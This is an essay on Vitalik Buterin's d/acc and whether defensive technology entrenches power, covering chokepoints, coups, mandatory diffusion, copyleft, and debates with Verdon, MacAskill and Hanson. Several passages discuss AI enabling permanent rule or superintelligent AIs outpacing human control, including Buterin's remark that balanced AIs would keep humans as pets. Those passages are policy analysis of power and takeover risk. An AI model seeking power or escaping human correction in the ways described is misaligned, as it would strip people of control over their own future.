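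### Governments that outsiders can no longer stop

Foreign armies have ended some of the worst governments in history. The Khmer Rouge had caused the deaths of well over a million people when Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove them from power within weeks. Tanzanian forces helped overthrow Idi Amin in Uganda in April 1979. If defenders had had a large enough advantage, neither invasion would have succeeded. But that advantage would also have stopped many invasions that served only the invader, and those have been far more common than rescues.

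Economic pressure is a more common way to influence a foreign government, and resilience weakens it too. South Africa's apartheid government invested heavily in making liquid fuel from coal, which helped it withstand oil embargoes. Equipment that reduces dependence on long supply chains is of little use as a weapon, but it can still help a government resist foreign pressure.

Whether resilience entrenches a government depends largely on who controls the equipment. A state-owned fuel plant reduces a government's dependence on foreigners but makes its citizens rely on it more. Solar panels on private roofs also reduce the country's need for imported fuel, but the government can't punish a rebellious town by cutting off its power. Decentralized equipment is therefore much less useful to a dictator, although it still makes sanctions less painful for the country.

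### Defenses that run through a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a supplier, platform or standard that others depend on and whose owner can cut them off. Defensive technology can create one even when the threat is real and the protection works. In 2023 Buterin gave the example of email, where the need to block spam has left a few large providers handling most messages. These providers judge incoming mail partly by the sending server's reputation. A new server has none, so its messages may go to the spam folder, which gives its users a reason to switch to a large provider.

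Security companies can benefit from a similar cycle. If attackers choose their targets at random, a company that protects 60% of customers will be the first to see about 60% of new attacks, while one that protects 5% will be the first to see only about 5%. The larger company can use what it learns to offer better protection, which attracts more customers.

Owners of these services sometimes use the power they gain from them. In August 2017 Cloudflare, which shields websites from floods of malicious traffic, dropped the neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told employees that the decision was arbitrary and that nobody should have that power. Cloudflare could have done the same to any other customer that needed its protection. Starlink's owner has comparable power over Ukraine's communications, and Project Glasswing let Anthropic choose who received a powerful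 security tool first.

A chokepoint is less dangerous when users can leave. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, issues free certificates that let browsers set up encrypted connections to websites. It now serves hundreds of millions of sites, so in one sense it has become a chokepoint. But it uses an open standard that other issuers have adopted, and a site owner can often switch to one of them by changing a few settings. Funders of defensive technology could require a similar way out of any service that people might come to depend on.

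### What still moves power around

Foreign conquest is a minor cause of political change today. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two-thirds of them, and foreign intervention only about 5%. Protecting these leaders from their own generals would therefore have directly kept many more of them in power than making their countries harder to invade.

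A state that is safe from invasion can still collapse. In 1991 the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and no army could have conquered it, but it broke up after economic failure, reforms that its leaders could not control, and independence movements in its republics. Apartheid also ended despite South Africa's preparations for sanctions, and protest at home played a large part.

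Peaceful competition moves power between countries as well. Japan and South Korea became rich, and China grew enormously, partly by adopting technology invented elsewhere, without conquering the countries they were catching up with. Owners can also sell or give away what they hold. MacAskill accepts that star systems might change hands this way, but he expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the initial one because people who start with nothing have little to trade.

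Migration limits rulers who need workers and taxpayers. Persuasion can change what rulers want, or what their subjects will tolerate. Defenses against deception could interfere with persuasion if people use them to screen out unwelcome arguments along with lies. An AI assistant that protects its owner from manipulation has to decide what counts as manipulation. If it judged new ideas by its owner's existing beliefs, it would make those beliefs harder to change.

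Advanced AI could weaken several of these forces. A government whose machines do all the work loses little when people emigrate, and one with loyal robot soldiers has less reason to fear a coup. Rulers have always died, but MacAskill expects medical advances or digital copies to let some hold power indefinitely. He imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. He also suggests that a ruler could design new AI citizens to approve of the regime, which would then hardly need to watch them.

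These are possibilities, and a government would have to master several difficult technologies to combine them. But they would make easy defense riskier. Today, a country that nobody can invade will probably change from within sooner or later. If AI prevented that, outside pressure might be the only remaining way to change the government, and easy defense would remove much of that pressure.

### Keeping many AIs in balance

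One way to avoid this outcome is to prevent any single government or company from controlling the strongest AI. Buterin calls this "polytheistic AI", in which every country, and perhaps every company and person, has its own AI. He told 80,000 Hours that it is clearly better than a single all-powerful AI according to any political theory based on human history. But he doubts that it would be stable, because one AI could easily get ahead.

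Easy defense would help because rivals would not have to be equal. If k is 5, everyone is safe from conquest as long as the owner of the strongest AI has no more than five times the resources of the owner of the weakest. Whether rivals stay that close depends on how quickly AI improves. Open-weights models are six months behind closed models, and the faster AI improves, the larger the difference in capability that gap represents. If capability doubles once a year, a developer six months behind has a system about 70% as capable as the leader's. If it doubles every two months, the developer's system is only an eighth as capable.

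Buterin's doubts also come from experience. Ethereum's developers have tried to keep any one group from controlling the network. The computers that confirm its transactions can run any of several interchangeable programs. If more than two-thirds ran the same one, a bug could cause the network to confirm false records as final. The most popular program, Prysm, once had a share above 70%, but by late 2023 it had fallen below 45%.

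Developers and users had campaigned for people to switch, and Buterin credits the change to this deliberate effort rather than to an automatic market process. They also worked to spread the network's computers across more countries and to limit large staking pools, which combine many people's ether and can gain influence over the network. He sees Ethereum as a test of an old libertarian dream in which social pressure replaces a government's competition regulator, and he thinks the test has succeeded "to some extent".

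The effort has had practical benefits. In May 2023, bugs in Prysm and another program, Teku, twice stopped the network from finalizing transactions, once for about 25 minutes and once for about an hour. Computers running other programs kept working, and the network recovered without anyone having to step in.

AI companies would be much harder to persuade than Ethereum's users. Someone who switches from Prysm to a rival program gives up almost nothing and makes their own money safer, because everyone on the network suffers if it fails. An AI company that slows down to let competitors catch up loses customers, and its customers lose access to the best model. The Ethereum campaign also relied on people being able to notice and correct a growing imbalance. Buterin fears that no one will be able to do this once AIs are more powerful than humans.

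## Whether proponents see entrenchment as a feature or a risk

Buterin wants one political condition to last, in which many people and groups hold power and nobody can dominate the rest. In *d/acc*, he favors technologies that distribute power over ones that concentrate it "in the hands of a singular elite". He also wants defenses that keep people safe without assuming that good people, or good AIs, are in charge. In The Clouds, a podcast about d/acc, similarly describes d/acc as acceleration "protected from consolidation to a centralized authority".

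Power can stay dispersed even if the same holders keep it forever. Economists measure how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of the companies' shares. Dividing 1 by the total gives the effective number of equal holders. For the four unequal powers in the earlier example, this is

1 / (0.48² + 0.28² + 0.14² + 0.10²) ≈ 3.

Someone who cares only about how widely power is dispersed would be equally happy whether the largest and smallest powers trade places every decade or no one's position ever changes.

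### What Buterin leaves open

Buterin doesn't discuss a world in which several powers each keep their share indefinitely in either of his two main essays on d/acc. He came closest when he discussed growth rates with 80,000 Hours, where he treated constant ratios of power as safer than one leader pulling further and further ahead. Constant ratios are much less reassuring for anyone who starts with 10% of the power, because they would stay at 10%.

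Other passages suggest that he would object to a world where great inequality was permanent. He wants people to have the knowledge and resources to shape their own lives, as well as freedom from interference, and someone stuck in poverty behind a secure border would have only freedom from interference. In the 2023 essay he also rejected outright a lasting balance of power among many superintelligent AIs, writing that humans would be their pets even if the AIs kept each other in check.

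He would presumably want power to keep moving among people too. But neither essay says how much inequality would be acceptable, or who would correct it once defense made everyone's position secure.

His more recent idea of "sanctuary technology" doesn't settle this either. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses systems that offer safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom. Such a system helps the people inside it withstand whoever rules outside, but it doesn't change the world outside.

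### The lock-ins he fears

Buterin is much clearer about the kinds of entrenchment he expects if d/acc fails. In one, a protector takes charge in a world where attacking is easy, and then keeps power permanently.

If attack is easy, the protector should also be easy to overthrow, so its rule would not obviously last "for good." The protector could prevent an overthrow by keeping weapons away from everyone else, which would mean watching everyone closely. Its rule is therefore likely to be permanent only if it also has the surveillance behind the other lock-in Buterin fears.

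Buterin introduces this fear with a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a despot could not be everywhere, so opponents could usually find somewhere to hide and regroup. Modern transport reduced the protection that distance gave them, and Buterin fears that AI will remove the limit on a ruler's attention. A government could let a protest go ahead, identify the participants and quietly arrest them later.

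His evidence is that OpenAI served more than 100 million customers in 2023 with about 500 employees, one for every 200,000 customers. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of 16 million, one for every 180 people. The comparison shows how much work software can save, but it exaggerates the danger, because OpenAI's customers wanted its service and the subjects of a dictatorship would try to evade it.

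Buterin also fears that attempts to make AI safe could produce the same result. He argues that if only one international body could build superintelligence, it would naturally become a small world government. Strict licensing might reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of permanent totalitarian rule. He sees entrenchment as a risk of safety measures, so he doesn't accept a defense just because it works.

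### What the polls asked

Buterin used nine polls on three platforms, described in his 2023 essay, to find out whether others share this fear. Each poll asked respondents to choose between delay and a monopoly whose holder would have a ten-year head start, and delay won all nine.

Buterin acknowledged that each poll was small but thought the uniform result made up for it. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since delay would have won all nine polls only once in 512 tries if people had been evenly divided and the polls independent. But repeating the question could not correct for the unusual audience that Nielsen pointed out.

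The polls also left out the outcome Buterin prefers, in which many groups have advanced AI and none dominates. They show that his followers disliked a ten-year monopoly, but not whether they would accept a permanent division of power among several holders.

Buterin drew a practical idea from them, wondering whether people might prefer a ban on extremely advanced AI combined with a requirement to open-source the models that remained legal. The open-source requirement became much more important in his later writing.

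### *Balance of Power* and forced sharing

In *Balance of Power*, published on December 30, 2025, Buterin considers how to stop any one group from pulling far ahead. He fears big business, big government and what he calls the "big mob", a mass of people united against an enemy. In the past, large organizations were clumsy, and their knowledge leaked to competitors. Automation now makes large organizations easier to run, and proprietary technology lets people use a product without learning how to make or change it.

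His main remedy is mandatory diffusion, which means requiring the owners of a technology to let others learn from it or build on it. His examples are the European Union's common charging port and bans on noncompete agreements, so that workers can take their know-how to a new employer. He also suggests a tax that would be higher for more proprietary products and zero if the maker shared the technology.

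A simple model shows what diffusion could achieve. Suppose a leader's technology improves by 10% a year and a follower's own work improves its technology by 5%. The follower also closes a fraction d of the gap each year by copying. The leader's relative advantage stops growing when both improve at the same rate, which happens when the leader is

r = 1 + 0.05/d

times as advanced as the follower. If the follower copies nothing, the ratio grows without limit. If it closes 1% of the gap each year, the ratio settles at 6. At 5% the ratio settles at 2, and at 10% it settles at 1.5.

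This helps explain why diffusion and d/acc fit together. If military strength is proportional to technology, a defense multiplier of 5 protects the follower as long as it closes at least 1.25% of the gap each year. With a multiplier of 1.5, it would have to close 10%. Governments therefore need to force less sharing when defense is easier, and a smaller defensive advantage is enough if more technology is shared. Buterin also needs defense because diffusion puts dangerous technology in more hands.

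In this model, diffusion limits the leader's advantage, but the follower never overtakes the leader. Diffusion could therefore produce a world where power is dispersed but the ranking is fixed, a possibility that Buterin's essays on d/acc don't discuss. The ranking would change only if followers used what they had learned to make better discoveries of their own.

Forced sharing could also reduce the leader's incentive to invest. If the leader's annual growth fell from 10% to 8% as a result, its technology would be about 31% less advanced after 20 years. Followers would eventually slow down too, since they would have less to copy.

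### Copyleft and adversarial interoperability

Buterin's other two methods require less from legislators. In July 2025 he explained why he had come to prefer copyleft licenses for software. A permissive license lets a company put free code into a closed product, whereas a copyleft license requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source.

Vitalik Buterin used to favor permissive licenses because they help code spread. He changed his mind partly because open source had become common enough that companies would accept licenses requiring them to share their own code, and partly because the cryptocurrency industry had become too mercenary for him to count on people sharing their work out of goodwill. He also argued that when bigger organizations make faster progress, some pressure to share is needed to stop one of them from eventually controlling everything.

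Adversarial interoperability means connecting to a platform without its owner's permission. For example, someone could write an alternative app for a social network that let users choose their own filters and still read their friends' posts. Users would no longer have to lose contact with friends on the network to avoid the owner's choices.

Platform owners can block tools that connect to their services or sue the companies that make them. In December 2023 a small company released Beeper Mini, an app that let people with Android phones use Apple's iMessage. Apple blocked it within days, and the developer gave up after several attempts to restore the service. Earlier, Facebook successfully sued Power Ventures, which let people manage several social networks in one place.

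### Who would enforce the sharing

These methods redistribute power as well as defend people, so they raise the question of who is strong enough to do it.

| Method | Who can make a reluctant company comply | How the method could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing rules or taxes | A government | Officials exempt their allies, or themselves |
| Copyleft license | A court, if someone sues | The company has an AI write new code that does the same job |
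| Adversarial interoperability | Nobody, if outsiders can connect anyway | The platform blocks them, or the law sides with it |

Copyleft depends on copyright law, which states enforce. Many copyleft licenses also require sharing modified code only when it is distributed, so a company that runs the code only on its own servers can keep its changes private. Some stricter licenses require sharing in that case too. Interoperability needs the least authority, and in some countries governments could help most by repealing laws against it.

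Mandatory diffusion needs a government stronger than the companies it regulates. Yak Collective's *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays* (2026), an AI-written digest of a study group's discussion, describes Buterin's answer as a government that acts as a referee instead of a player. The distinction is useful because setting a charging standard gives officials much less control than running a phone company would. But a tax on secrecy would require officials to judge how proprietary each product is, and companies would lobby them over those judgments.

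Diffusion would not require a world government, because one large market's rules can change products worldwide. Apple gave its new iPhones the EU's standard port everywhere in 2023 because making a separate model for Europe was not worth the trouble. Several large markets could each set their own rules, and a mistake by one would not bind the others. Governments would be far less willing to share their own military technology, so diffusion would do least to limit the holders of power Buterin considers most dangerous.

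Members of the Yak Collective group also doubted that ideas from software would work for physical goods. People can copy a program without taking it from its owner, but they can't do that with an apple. A few companies own the factories and design tools for complex chips, so publishing a chip's design would not let a town make one. Participants thought that encryption and cheap drones still help individuals less than fighter jets and other sophisticated weapons help central powers.

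This is a strong objection to treating openness as enough. It is weaker against d/acc as a whole, because a household can own a solar panel without being able to manufacture it. The household stays independent until the panel needs replacing, and then several competing manufacturers would protect its independence better than a published design would.

### Supporters of a lasting lead

Some people who share Buterin's fear of permanent dictatorship want a particular group of countries to stay ahead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends that democracies use AI to gain military superiority while sharing its benefits with countries that support them. He says the advantage might be temporary, but his optimistic outcome is an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand. He treats entrenchment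 as a feature, although he would entrench a system of government more than any one ruler.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is more explicit about what would happen to the losers of the AI race. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could remove every threat that dictators have historically faced. In his plan, once the United States had clearly won, it would offer its rivals a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted limits on their AI. The deal could make war less likely, but the promise of noninterference might also entrench the dictatorships that accepted it.

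Buterin would rather limit everyone equally, and his main worry about a lead is that its holder may not stay benevolent or give it up. The American nuclear monopoly offers some support to each side. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to conquer the world. It proposed international control of atomic energy, but on terms the Soviet Union rejected. The monopoly ended when the Soviets tested their own bomb, which spies had helped them build. If AI let a leader keep its secrets and extend its advantage, the world would depend much more on the leader's willingness to stop.

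Clifford's questions for def/acc founders don't clearly favor either view. They cover preserving human agency, which would suit Buterin, and equipping governments against terrorists, which could strengthen existing states. The program's business model also creates pressure toward entrenchment, because an investor in a defensive startup makes the most money if the company becomes very large and its customers find it hard to leave. A founder who agreed with Buterin would have to make it easy for customers to switch and give up some of that profit.

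### Verdon's case for competition

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the name Beff Jezos, also dislikes concentrated power. In a March 2023 conversation recorded in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he said that e/acc began partly as mockery of people who would dismantle the economic system and "give the keys to a few hall monitors". Buterin makes the same complaint, in milder terms, about safety plans that rely on small groups.

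Buterin and Verdon debated on a podcast from the investment firm a16z in March 2026. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) lists among their topics whether anyone can steer acceleration and whether open source will determine who benefits. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a secondhand account without direct quotations, Verdon thinks broad and competitive progress spreads power faster than anyone can concentrate it. On this view, slowing down to build safeguards is dangerous because less scrupulous developers will pull ahead.

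Verdon is right that competition can disperse power without anyone planning it. No law makes the leading companies share their methods, yet open-weights models have kept following the best closed ones and, by Alexander's estimate, are now about six months behind. In the model above, this happens when followers copy quickly enough.

But competition does not guarantee that they will. According to the same account, the internet spread information widely before a few platforms came to control access to it, and training a leading AI model takes chips that only a few companies make and few can afford in large numbers. The account treats the chips as a problem for Buterin, since voting systems on a blockchain cannot produce more of them. They are at least as much of a problem for Verdon, because faster progress could increase the advantage of whoever already owns the most.

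In the debate, Buterin argued for slowing down a little. Coinlive reports that he considers human-level AI in eight years safer than in four, and thinks a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable. He also questioned whether humanity can choose the slower path. A short delay would give people time to build defenses, but a very long one could itself entrench power by preserving the lead of whichever countries and companies were ahead when it began.

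The deeper disagreement is about what should survive. The e/acc principles that Verdon helped write in 2022 give no special preference to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. Buterin openly wants humans to keep meaningful control over their future, which is also a kind of permanence.

### Keeping the future open

Longtermists, who think that improving the distant future is a moral priority, often object to entrenchment because today's values may be wrong. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues for a "morally exploratory world", where many ways of life compete and people can keep correcting their mistakes. He supports political experiments, free speech and fairly free migration so that people can compare societies and move to better ones.

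MacAskill also identifies a "lock-in paradox". To keep values from being fixed too early, people may have to make some institutions and ideas, such as the rules that protect open debate, very hard to change. Buterin's position is an example, because he wants to entrench the dispersion of power so that other things can change.

The two aims still differ in emphasis. In a world of 50 secure dictatorships, power would be dispersed, but people could explore very little. MacAskill's goal requires that people be free to argue and to leave. A defense multiplier doesn't measure those freedoms, only how hard it is for attackers to break in.

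Robin Hanson, an economist who joined Buterin and Eli Dourado on Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), is more worried about a lack of competition between cultures. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that the world's cultures have merged into a few large ones. Harmful norms used to disappear when the groups that held them failed, but now they can spread almost everywhere before the damage is obvious. Strong borders could help by keeping more cultures separate. But his argument also depends on failing cultures shrinking or changing, and they might not do so if defense were very easy.

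Dourado, an economist, has written mostly about obstacles to growth. He has long argued that environmental reviews delay useful projects in the United States, including geothermal power. Such rules can entrench existing arrangements by giving many people a chance to block something new. D/acc faces a similar risk, because a society can disperse power so widely that nobody is able to build its defenses.

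### Constitutional limits

Dispersing power does not set limits on how its many holders may use it. Buterin acknowledged in 2023 that local rulers can rob and oppress people when the central ruler is far away. The Yak Collective group made the same point with the example of a school, where children fear the angry teacher in the room more than the distant but more powerful principal. One participant also shared outside criticism of Buterin's essay suggesting that states may have arisen in response to the failures of mobs. If so, decentralization needs enforceable limits on what each local power can do.

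Constitutions can entrench those limits without entrenching the people in charge, depending on their wording. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would abolish the country's division into states, but it does not guarantee each state's existence, and three states merged into Baden-Württemberg in 1952. The American constitution protects a particular allocation of power, because no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. At the first census in 1790, Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. Every state still has two senators, although California now has about 68 times as many people as Wyoming.

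A d/acc constitution would do better to follow the German example. It could guarantee that many independent groups hold power and that people can leave them, without guaranteeing any group its current share. Someone would still have to enforce it, and no court can overrule the world's strongest governments.

Ethereum offers a partial alternative, because people can refuse to accept a change to its rules. In 2016 its developers rewrote the network's records to undo a large theft. An informal vote had supported this, but votes were weighted by how much ether each voter held, so a few wealthy owners dominated it. Opponents kept running the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. The option to leave limited what the majority could impose, but it worked only because both sides could keep a copy of the same records. Groups that disagree about how to govern a city don't have this option,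 because a city can't be copied.

### Whether culture is enough

Without a court, dispersed power depends on people continuing to want it. Buterin credits deliberate effort with reducing the share of Ethereum's most popular program, and he hopes a broad coalition will make a similar effort for d/acc. That may work for years, but Hanson's argument about drift implies that over centuries the commitment to decentralization would change along with other values.

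If the commitment has a 90% chance of surviving each decade, it has about a 35% chance of lasting a century and a 4% chance of lasting three. For an even chance of lasting 300 years, the risk of losing it would have to stay below about 2.3% a decade. Its long-term prospects would be much better if people could restore it after losing it, but a ruler who used the lapse to take permanent control would make that impossible.

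Buterin's own experience suggests the risk is well above 2.3%. In *d/acc* he observes that many powerful actors who used to honor principles such as common humanity, at least sometimes, now openly pursue their own interests. Six months later he was recommending copyleft, a rule that courts can enforce, because he no longer trusted his own industry to follow the norm of sharing voluntarily.
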